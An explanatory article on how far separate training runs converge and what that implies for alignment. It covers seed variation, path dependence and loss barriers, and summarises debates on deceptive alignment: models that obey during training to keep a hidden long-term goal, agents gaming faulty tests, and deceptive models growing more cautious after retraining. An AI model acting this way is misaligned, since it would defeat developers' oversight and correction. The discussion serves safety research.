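# Whether training runs converge to similar models, and whether convergence predicts alignment

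## What it means for two training runs to reach the same model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Chance enters into it. If a developer trains the same network twice on the same data and changes only the random choices, the two results will almost never match number for number, though they may behave so similarly that nobody using them could tell them apart. Convergence between training runs is the degree to which separate runs end in the same model. (Engineers also say that a single run "converges" when its error stops falling, which is a different matter.)

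Convergence matters for AI safety because developers train a model and then examine the result, rather than writing its goals in by hand. If separate runs converge, a safety test on one model is informative about the others. Whether convergence also makes a good outcome more likely is harder to answer and depends partly on what "the same model" means.

### How a training run works

A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and the strength of each connection between neurons is called a weight. A training run starts from random weights, so the first outputs are noise. The run then goes through the data in small batches, in shuffled order, and for each batch it computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. A language model predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word or a piece of one. Its loss on one token is −log p, where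 p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6.

Calculus then supplies the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The program steps the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a large run repeats the step many thousands of times.

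Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (reinforcement learning).

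The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer's other choices make up the training recipe: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the objective and the settings. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) treats a recipe as defining a probability distribution over possible models, from which each seed draws one. The narrower that distribution is, the more the runs converge.

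How much results vary across random seeds depends on the test. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable results, with some exceptions, across ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in accuracy on standard tests across seeds, even when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, held fairly steady. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models with 3 billion weights. An extra stage of training on artificial data changed their results in the same direction for every category of practical task in all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

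Random seeds also affect post-training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the starting values of some added weights and the order of the examples. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar covers only the sampling of test questions. A difference between two recipes may therefore be noise if each was run only once.

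All of these comparisons use scores, which are a loose standard. Two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and still give different answers to as many as 40.

### Five respects in which models can match

Two models may share their weights, their predictions on familiar inputs, their internal representations, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or their goals.

Two models with the same architecture and identical weights are the same program, but models with different weights can also behave identically. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, and a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse a simple network that multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, W₁, and then by a second, W₂, so that the output is W₂W₁x.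 For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. With single numbers instead of matrices, the weights 2 and 3 multiply an input by 6, and so do the weights 1 and 6. Because exact equality is such a strict test, some researchers instead check whether training error stays low along the straight line between two models' weights.

Predictions are easier to compare, because a given output means the same thing for both models. One can count how often two models give the same answer, or compare the probabilities they assign. The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/p′(y)], where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities for each possible answer y. It equals zero only when the models assign the same probability to every answer.

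A representation is the set of internal numbers by which a model encodes an input. In a broad class of models that includes many language models, if two models assign exactly equal probabilities on all inputs, then under a mild condition their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this is not guaranteed when the probabilities are very close but not equal.

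Nielsen and colleagues construct models in which every input and every possible answer has a vector, and an answer becomes more probable the better its vector lines up with the input's. Lengthening the answer vectors makes a model almost certain of the best-aligned answer. A second model swaps the answer vectors around and moves each input's vector along with its answer. Both models are almost certain of the same answers, and the divergence between them shrinks towards zero as the answer vectors grow. Yet for some swaps, no linear transformation turns one model's input vectors into the other's. They also found dissimilar representations in real image classifiers that performed about equally well.

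Part of the disagreement about representations is over what should count as a difference. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey dozens of measures, some of which ignore only the order of the neurons while others ignore any rotation or any invertible linear transformation. The matrix Q above is such a transformation, so it makes no difference under the most tolerant measures. Braun and colleagues use a stricter standard and compare how similar each pair of inputs looks inside the network. By that standard, networks can solve the same task with very different representations. They found weights that solved a classification task perfectly while the internal points for its items traced the shape of an elephant. But among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the pattern of similarities is unique. Networks can also have the same representation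 and different outputs, because replacing W₂ while keeping W₁ changes the output but not the representation.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other trained by gradient descent to copy the first network's output. The evolved network built the image from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained network scattered the same information across disconnected pieces. Varying individual weights changed the evolved network's picture in far more meaningful ways than the trained network's. Because the two networks came from different procedures, the comparison shows how much networks with the same output can differ internally, but not how much two seeds of one recipe usually differ.

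Safety questions tend to concern how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every training picture shows either a red square or a blue circle. If one model sorts them by colour and another by shape, the two will agree on every training picture but disagree on a red circle. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on a given set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that models tend to disagree more on inputs unlike the training data. Matching representations don't rule out such disagreement, since researchers measure those on a fixed set of inputs too.

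Goals are the hardest to compare. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward in training is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the highest reward. The agent might want reward itself, or something close to it. It might have a different long-term goal, such as power, and behave well to keep its influence after training, which many researchers call deceptive alignment. Or it might have a set of narrow habits that happen to fit the training tasks. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and radically different behaviour after release.

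This is a causal argument, and no experiment has yet compared three such agents side by side. The argument suggests that developers could tell some of them apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept, even if it knew that developers would then retrain it, while one that wants lasting influence would decline and so look better behaved. Passing one unfamiliar test therefore doesn't show which goal an agent has. Two agents with the same goal may also behave differently if their skills or their beliefs about their situation differ.

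### Path dependence, inductive bias and attractors

Path dependence is how much a final model's behaviour depends on the details of training. The term became prominent in AI safety through posts in 2022 about whether training would produce deceptive models. Inductive bias is a training process's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In the example of the coloured shapes, a process that reliably produces models that sort by colour has a strong inductive bias and, in that respect, little path dependence.

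A marble on a curved surface roughly illustrates both. In a single bowl, the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back there after a small nudge. The bottom is an attractor, a state to which a process returns after small disturbances. If the surface has two hollows of equal depth, where the marble ends up depends on where it starts, and more starting points lead to the wider hollow.

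How much a network's starting weights affect the result depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from random weights of different sizes, with ten seeds at each size. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, accuracy on the training images passed 99.5% at every starting weight size. On new images, average accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this gap almost unchanged. A standard, well-tuned recipe removed the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy on new images.

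One reason is that the tuned recipe includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the size of the starting weights gradually stops mattering. The result is limited evidence about convergence, because the size of the starting weights is part of the recipe and models with equal average accuracy can make different mistakes. Still, it is evidence against path dependence being a fixed property of neural networks, since the same architecture showed a great deal of it under one recipe and none, by this measure, under another.

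### Convergence and the chance of alignment

An aligned model pursues what its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Developers sometimes publish these intentions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, with support for human oversight as the highest priority. They also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that any given version of Claude could have harmful values. It therefore makes sense to speak of the probability that a training run produces an aligned model.

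Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is 0.7 and a developer does five runs. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are aligned is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If all five runs always have the same outcome, those chances are 0.7 and 0.3. The middle column below covers a case in between, where a fair coin decides whether the runs share one outcome or have independent outcomes.

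| Result of five runs | Independent | In between | All the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 0.168 | 0.434 | 0.7 |
| Some aligned, some misaligned | 0.830 | 0.415 | 0 |
| All misaligned | 0.002 | 0.151 | 0.3 |
| Average number aligned | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Convergence changes how the outcomes are correlated, but each run's own chance of being aligned stays at 0.7, as the bottom row shows. It makes it about four times as likely that every run is aligned, and raises the chance that none is from roughly 1 in 400 to 3 in 10. A developer who needs only one aligned model, and can reliably recognise it, does better with independent runs, which produce at least one with probability 0.998, while a developer who needs every copy to be aligned does better with identical runs.

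The 0.7 chance of alignment means different things for independent and identical runs. If runs are independent, it can be a frequency, meaning that seven in ten runs end up aligned. If runs are identical, they all reach the same model, and 0.7 is an observer's confidence that this model is aligned. If a trustworthy examination then shows that one run is aligned, the chance that the next run is aligned stays at 0.7 in the independent case and rises to 1 in the identical case. Convergence has this benefit only when a run is examined, and a finding of misalignment would apply to the other runs just as fully.

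An argument from convergence to alignment therefore needs a premise about which outcome the runs reach, and cannot assume that training selects what developers want. If some of the tests in the coding example are wrong, an agent that only writes correct code will fail them and earn less reward than an agent that also games them. Stronger selection for reward would then push separate runs towards the same unintended motivation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that real training stops well short of the maximum reward and that intended motivations may have a head start from pretraining, so it remains open which influence is strongest.

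## The 2022 argument that both stable and variable training favour deception

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that training would by default produce deceptively aligned models whether or not separate runs converge. If so, convergence makes little difference to the danger, because most runs would produce deceptive models if they varied, and all of them would if they converged.

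Hubinger distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that can write a function correctly may still reproduce a bug that programmers often make. The output misrepresents what the model knows, but it doesn't serve an ulterior goal, as a deceptively aligned model's output would.

Because a deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave alike in training, inductive bias determines which one a run produces, as with the coloured shapes. Hubinger thought researchers understood inductive bias poorly, so he analysed two extremes, high and low path dependence. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but accepted that the truth could lie in between.

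### Three models that would pass the same training

The argument assumes training so thorough that a model can do well only by understanding exactly what its developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the gold coin always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Developers can correct that by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them repeating such corrections, which researchers call adversarial training, until the model no longer misunderstands what they want.

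But a model can understand a goal without sharing it, and he describes three kinds of model that would pass. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own, fully specified inside it. A corrigibly aligned model wants to do whatever some source indicates, such as the developers' wishes, and has to find out what that is. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal of its own, and does what training rewards so that training won't change that goal.

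Hubinger borrows a comparison from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it requires, and Blaise Pascal follows it because he is afraid of Hell.

The three models would act alike until the deceptive one found a chance to do something catastrophic that its developers could not correct in time. Hubinger counts everything before that moment as training, even if people are already using the model. The argument therefore still applies if developers keep training a model after its release.

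### If the route through training matters

Hubinger cites a study of BERT, an early language model, as evidence for high path dependence. Copies fine-tuned on the same data sometimes handled new material very differently from one another. In reinforcement learning, too, the same set-up can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in another.

If the route matters, an outcome is more likely when each step towards it improves performance a lot and when it takes few steps. Gradient descent favours steep improvements, and a long route leaves more chances for training to go elsewhere. Hubinger starts every route from a model that follows proxies, which are rough goals that usually coincide with the real one, such as going right in CoinRun. The model also builds up knowledge of the world, which eventually includes how training works and what its developers are trying to achieve.

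To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it acquired that knowledge. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for any complicated goal. Once going right earns the coin nearly every time, refining the proxy helps only a little more, while learning more about the world still helps a lot. Gradient descent should therefore improve both together, or improve knowledge first. A very simple goal could be an exception, so he guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining on text alone would not make language models deceptive.

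The model usually ends up containing an accurate representation of what the developers want, but its actions still follow cruder proxies. Connecting that representation to its actions would immediately improve performance, and Hubinger sees two ways to do this.

One is to replace the proxies with a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever the model's knowledge identifies as the developers' goal. That produces a corrigibly aligned model, but only if the pointer refers to the right thing. What one particular person says, what the head of the company says and what a certain computer has in its memory may agree in most situations and differ in others. Each wrong pointer lowers performance until training corrects it. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If it saw a human first, it will keep following the human even after it learns which bird is its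 mother.

The other way is to keep the proxy and extend its time horizon. An agent that wanted coins in the current episode (one attempt at the task) now wants coins indefinitely. If it understands training, it can work out that obeying now will leave it free to collect coins later. Learning more about the developers' wishes then improves its behaviour immediately, because it has no pointer to correct. Hubinger considers this a small change with a large benefit, and therefore the most likely of the three outcomes.

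All three end points are stable in this account. A model with perfect proxies, for example, would gain nothing by becoming deceptive. A deceptive model performs equally well whatever its goal, so the gradient stops correcting that goal, which stays roughly where early training left it. Two runs could therefore both produce deceptive models with quite different goals.

### If every run reaches the same solution

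The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a small network trains for a very long time without learning the rule behind its arithmetic examples, then learns it exactly. Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data.

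Neither finding is conclusive for large models. Hubinger agreed with a questioner that grokking in the arithmetic experiment disappears without weight decay, so it depends partly on how the network is trained. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, including the same kind of arithmetic and a standard image-recognition test. Both led to the same features, but the networks encoded them differently.

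If the route doesn't matter, only the properties of the finished model do. Hubinger considers simplicity, meaning how little information the weights need in order to specify the model's method, and speed, meaning how little computation the model needs for each answer. He pictures a model in three parts:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world knowledge + complexity of its planning method + complexity of its goal

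Every model that passes the training needs about the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the last term differs. An internally aligned model has to store the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to store a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as getting coins forever, and a goal like that stays short however complicated the developers' goal becomes. Hubinger adds that far more goals would work for a deceptive model than for an aligned one.

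Selecting for speed favours alignment, because a deceptive model that wants coins must work out that obeying will help it get them before it starts the task. But Hubinger expects that selecting strongly for speed would produce worse models. He cites a machine translation experiment with networks of different sizes, in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text and larger ones did better. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a network's size limits how much it can store as well as how much it can compute. A commenter on the talk also points out that computing power is always scarce, so some pressure towards speed should remain even among models that generalise well.

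Hubinger measures the problem in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. If training favours deception over alignment by 1,024 to 1, developers are 10 bits "underwater" and need an intervention that shifts the odds by that factor. He did not know the true figure, but he thought 10 bits might be manageable and 10,000 could require a fundamentally different way of training.

When asked for probabilities in the comments, Hubinger put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, and at about 70% if they did the same with language modelling. He put the chance of deceptively aligned language models at about 30% if language modelling turned out to be the first route to AI that transforms society. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously, but his expectations seem to have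 depended heavily on the training method, even though his argument reaches the same conclusion in both scenarios. He also put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment at about 60%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, called this quite implausible and put the total risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20%.

Under either scenario, Hubinger doubts that developers can remove deception by training against examples of it. If they catch a deceptive model misbehaving and retrain it, the model only has to become more cautious about when it misbehaves, which is a smaller change than acquiring a new goal. Developers have a better chance under high path dependence, because they could inspect and correct a model's proxies early, before it has any reason to hide them.

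### What path dependence means in practice

Less than two weeks later, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) set out what would have to be true for such early corrections to work. They treat path dependence as several properties that they suspect, but have not proved, occur together.

Some of these properties concern separate runs: how much models from different seeds differ, how much a small change in the recipe matters, and whether the differences form a continuous range or a few distinct clusters. Others concern a single run: whether a model that has entered one cluster stays there, whether researchers can predict the finished model from a half-trained one, whether the effects of early interventions last, and whether circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out one part of a task) survive to the end. The last property is whether a researcher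 can tell which of two finished models training is more likely to produce just by inspecting them, or has to work out the order in which training built their parts.

Hebbar and Hubinger use small diagrams to show why the order in which a network learns features can matter. In one, the network learns features A and B in either order and ends up the same, so learning A faster doesn't change the final model. In another, A leads to C and B leads to D, but C and D can't coexist, and an early push towards A or B can decide the outcome. If C goes with corrigible alignment and D with deception, a test for C or D shortly before training ends reliably predicts which kind of model will emerge. A third diagram is similar, except that a new component, E, appears at the end and destroys both C and D. Any safety property that depended on C is then lost, which makes the earlier test useless. They worry in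 particular that general-purpose circuitry might form late in training and replace much of what came before.

For developers, high path dependence has costs as well as benefits:

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a test halfway through training predict the final model? | Often, because early properties persist | Less reliably, because later training can replace them |
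| Can a small early intervention change the outcome? | Quite possibly | Probably not, because later training undoes it |
| Will labs with slightly different recipes get similar models? | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Can developers impose a theoretical preference, such as one for small circuits? | Hardly, because some solutions are much easier to reach than others | Perhaps |

The table puts path dependence on a single scale, on which models that keep their early properties also vary more between runs. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether these two traits go together. Runs could keep their early properties and still agree with each other if they all learned the same things in the same order. In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave an example of agreement. Induction heads, circuits that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form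 suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs.

Even when different seeds produce similar models, a deliberate change to training can also lead to a different one. One reader of the post was willing to bet that most current designs show basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another commenter replied with an example of a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Penalising large weights for only the first 100 steps or so made the network learn a different boundary between classes than it did in ordinary training, and it kept that boundary for at least 5,000 steps. The commenter argued that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same model, a simple nudge could supply the roughly 50 bits (2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵) needed to reach another.

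A further reply was that this is true but should not be called path dependence, since ordinary runs would practically never go there. The dispute is partly about wording, but it matters for safety because a developer can learn from agreement between seeds what repeating a recipe would produce, but much less about what a slightly different recipe would produce at another lab.

Robert Kirk, a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning, questioned whether all of machine learning is path dependent to the same degree. In his view, some training processes are highly path dependent and others may not be, so developers could choose a process partly on that basis. Hubinger agreed. The image classifiers of Das and colleagues fit Kirk's view, since one training recipe preserved the effect of the starting weights and another erased it. Kirk added that low path dependence is harder to establish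 than high path dependence, because it requires two models to match on practically every input. According to *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* (2023), path dependence is likely to differ even between aspects of a single model.

Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to path dependence, because the model's behaviour affects what it learns from next. An agent that finds one strategy early by chance will gather experience of that strategy, while a second agent explores others. In ordinary pretraining, the next passage of text is the same whatever the model predicted. One commenter on the path-dependence post expected this feedback between behaviour and training data to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. If that is right, two models could be very similar after pretraining and diverge when developers train them to act as agents.

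### Whether deception is the easier change

Kirk also challenged Hubinger's comparison of complexity. A deceptive model has to do well in training on purpose, so it too must represent what training rewards. If that representation is already part of a model's world knowledge, an aligned model's goal can refer to it. Specifying "do what training rewards" then needn't take more space than specifying "collect coins for ever", and the deceptive model would lose its advantage in simplicity.

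In reply to Kirk, Hubinger argued that a deceptive model can work out the developers' wishes afresh each time it runs, whereas a corrigible one needs a pointer to them stored in its weights. After the two talked, Kirk accepted this, but only for low path dependence and only as a point about simplicity. The version that persuaded Kirk assumes that the weights hold very little world knowledge, possibly just some model of physics, and that the model derives everything else as it runs. The weights would then contain no ready-made concept of the developers' goal to point at. Language models fit this assumption poorly, because they absorb many human concepts from the text they learn to predict.

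Kirk's other objections concern the high path-dependence story, and the concession doesn't affect them. One is that a model's knowledge of the developers' goal probably improves because the model is already using that knowledge to choose actions, in which case no large gap opens between knowledge and behaviour. Another is that lengthening a goal's horizon may be harder than it looks, because a habit such as wrapping up near the end of each task makes no sense as a goal with no time limit.

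David Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment is unlikely to emerge by default because a model can learn to act as its developers intend before it develops long-term goals. Deceptive alignment requires a model that pursues goals, cares about outcomes beyond the current episode, understands what its developers want and knows that it is in training. Pretraining gives a language model concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits. Fine-tuning can then tie the model's behaviour to those concepts while any goals it has are still short-term. A model with a wrong short-term goal has no reason to hide it, so each training example where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different actions pushes the model towards the intended goal. Wheaton puts the chance that deceptive alignment emerges by default in transformative AI below 1%.

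Wheaton adds that a long-term goal and an awareness of training help a model to deceive only if it has both. To illustrate, suppose the gain from deception is L × S, where L is how far ahead the model's goal reaches and S is how well it understands its situation. If both start at zero, a small increase in L gains nothing while S is zero, and vice versa, so the gradient points towards neither. The argument's weakness is that either property might develop for other reasons. Hubinger had argued that an agent needs to understand its situation to plan well, and a much later comment on his talk cites recent work on models' awareness of evaluations as support. Developers also want agents that can carry out long projects, though Wheaton expects them to begin with shorter tasks.

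Although they reach different conclusions, Wheaton and Hubinger both think a model can understand the developers' goal before adopting it. Wheaton expects training to correct the model's goal during that interval, while Hubinger expects it to extend the goal's time horizon instead. They disagree about which change gradient descent can make more easily.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds two gaps in Hubinger's version of the argument. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and a schemer is roughly a deceptively aligned model.) Hubinger leaves out models that simply want reward in the current episode, which would do at least as well in training as schemers. Carlsmith also doesn't see why gradient descent couldn't go directly to an aligned goal if it can reach a deceptive one without a long series of corrections.

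Gradient descent also moves in tiny steps, each in a direction that improves performance. Suppose an episode lasts an hour and the developers will keep watching for a year. If a coin-seeking agent's horizon grows from one hour to two, it still has no reason to behave as the developers want, so that step doesn't improve its performance. Hubinger's example removes the time limit all at once, and Carlsmith asks how the gradient at the first small step could reflect the benefit of the whole change. He considers this a relatively strong objection but not a decisive one, because a network with so many weights may be able to make the change gradually in a way that is hard to foresee.

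If such a route exists, the outcome depends on which suitable goal is closest to the model's current one. Many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may well be close. Fewer goals are aligned, but training has been pushing towards them from the start. For example, a model that has learned to collect round gold objects needs only a slight correction to collect gold coins instead. Carlsmith's analogy is a town with 100 Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones. The nearest restaurant to any given house is probably Chinese, unless the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood. Schemers' goals might be clustered in the same way, because a model with short-term goals has to develop longer-term ones to reach any of them.

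A model may not have a separate goal to edit. If its behaviour comes from many habits and rules of thumb, all formed within short episodes, then redirecting them all towards the distant future is a larger change than improving the model's aim within the episode. Carlsmith thinks this gives aligned models a further advantage. Unlike Hubinger, who emphasises simplicity, he thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal, though he isn't sure that either matters much.

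Carlsmith nonetheless finds the danger worrying, partly because a long-term goal might appear without any benefit from deception. Developers already train models to care about distant outcomes, for example by teaching them not to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for decades. Such training could go slightly wrong and give a model a long-term goal that nobody intended. Developers could try to correct the goal before the model understands that it is in training, but a model trained on vast amounts of text may already be close to understanding this.

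These arguments all concern models that nobody could yet examine. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that discussion of such failures had lacked grounding while models were incapable of them, and that researchers could now deliberately build and study a misaligned model. This can show how a deceptive model behaves, but to learn how often ordinary training would produce one, researchers also have to compare runs that nobody has steered towards deception.

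## One altered weight and whether runs end in the same basin

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that differed at the start by as little as one weight, and found that even these could end up as different models. Ordinary runs from different seeds differ in many random choices at once, whereas here the researchers made a single change at a chosen moment and measured its effect. The networks were standard image and language models, so the results show how far runs diverge but are not direct evidence about deception.

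### Two copies and one small change

The researchers train a network to a chosen step and copy it. They slightly change the weights of one copy, then train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order. Without this change, the copies finish identical, so any difference between them must come from the change.

To compare the finished networks, the researchers mix their weights. If θ and θ′ are the two lists of weights, then αθ + (1 − α)θ′ is a mixture in which the first network has share α. Letting α run from 0 to 1 traces the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the furthest that the training loss L rises above an even change from one end of the line to the other:

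barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 2.1, the barrier between them is at least 2. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the networks linearly connected and treat them as members of the same loss basin, a region where the loss stays low along the straight lines between models.

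Most of the experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. Kwok and colleagues measured each change relative to the size of the network's random starting weights. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% reliably led to a large barrier. They then applied the change to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Altering a single weight was still enough, even though the alteration was well below the random variation that computer hardware introduces.

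This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. By this measure, most of the path dependence in these runs arises very early in training. Ordinary runs should diverge at least as much as these pairs, because they also see their data in different orders.

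Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable, but combining them did not remove the early instability. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear, because the paper's main text reports that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while an appendix reports the opposite for both. The paper's title is a loose analogy, since small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew that way here.

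Pretrained networks were far more stable. The researchers trained a larger image classifier on one set of photographs, then fine-tuned it on another. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), changes of up to 1% left a barrier of at most 0.01. The weights still moved apart, by almost the same distance whether the change was 0.001% or 1%.

More pretraining did not always lower the barriers between fine-tuned language models, however. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, which both involve judging whether one text supports or answers another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems. They speculate that long pretraining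 makes a model brittle by fitting it too closely to its pretraining text. Each average covers only two runs, but the results are a reason not to assume that heavy pretraining makes post-training runs end in the same basin.

### Why averaging two identical functions can fail

A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they compute different things. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take a network with two hidden neurons:

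f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

The first neuron has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. The network returns whatever number it receives. If x is 3, the output is 3 − 0 = 3, and if x is −3, the output is 0 − 3 = −3.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, because the sum has the same two terms in a different order. But in the list of weights, every 1 becomes −1 and every −1 becomes 1. Averaging the two lists gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

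Suppose the training data consist of two examples, with target 1 at x = 1 and target −1 at x = −1. A mixture with share α of the original network outputs (2α − 1)²x, which gives these errors:

| Share of the original network | Output at x = 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The barrier is 1, even though the networks at the two ends compute the same function. It arises because a network's neurons can be reordered without changing the function it computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Researchers can account for this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before mixing the weights. In the example, matching undoes the swap and the barrier falls to zero.

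When Kwok and colleagues matched neurons in this way, the barriers did not fall. They conclude that the altered weight probably led to a real difference in function, since the two copies began with their neurons in the same order. Pairs with higher barriers also tended to have less similar internal representations. However, the matching method doesn't check every possible order, so a better match could exist.

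Like reordering, rescaling weights can create a barrier even when it doesn't change a model's output. Two successive weights of 0.01 and 600 multiply an input by 6, as do 600 and 0.01. Averaging the two pairs gives two weights of about 300, which together multiply the input by roughly 90,000. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, derive cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions has no upper limit.

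### Runs that share their early training

In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues split a single training run into two that continued with different random data orders. The resulting models were linearly connected if the split came after a short shared stretch of training. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that even fully separate runs end in the same basin once the neurons in one model are reordered to match the other. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then developed algorithms to find such an order, and used them to nearly eliminate the barrier between some separately trained image classifiers.

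Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models, four from each of eight seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of training text in the batch for three of the four models from each seed. The new row contained a passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented one, or random keyboard characters. The fourth model continued with the original text.

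Fifty steps later, the models that had seen either of the prose passages predicted it measurably better than models that hadn't. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage. The weights had still moved 44.1% as far apart as those of models from different seeds, but the barrier was only 3.0% as high as between seeds. The new row had therefore moved the model but left it in the same basin. This fits the earlier results on timing, since step 200 is about 2% of the way through training, and the most sensitive period may have passed by then.

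Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two models differ. In small networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026, *Flat oceans*) found large regions of weight settings that produce practically the same outputs on a given dataset. A network's weights can change a lot within such a region without visibly affecting its outputs on that data, although its outputs on other inputs may change.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) started several runs from one partly trained model and gave each a different data order. The later the runs branched, the less the finished models' predictions disagreed, and the decline followed a simple power law. A developer who wants several independent attempts at an aligned model would therefore get less variety from branching late than from training each one from scratch.

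### Matching separately trained transformers

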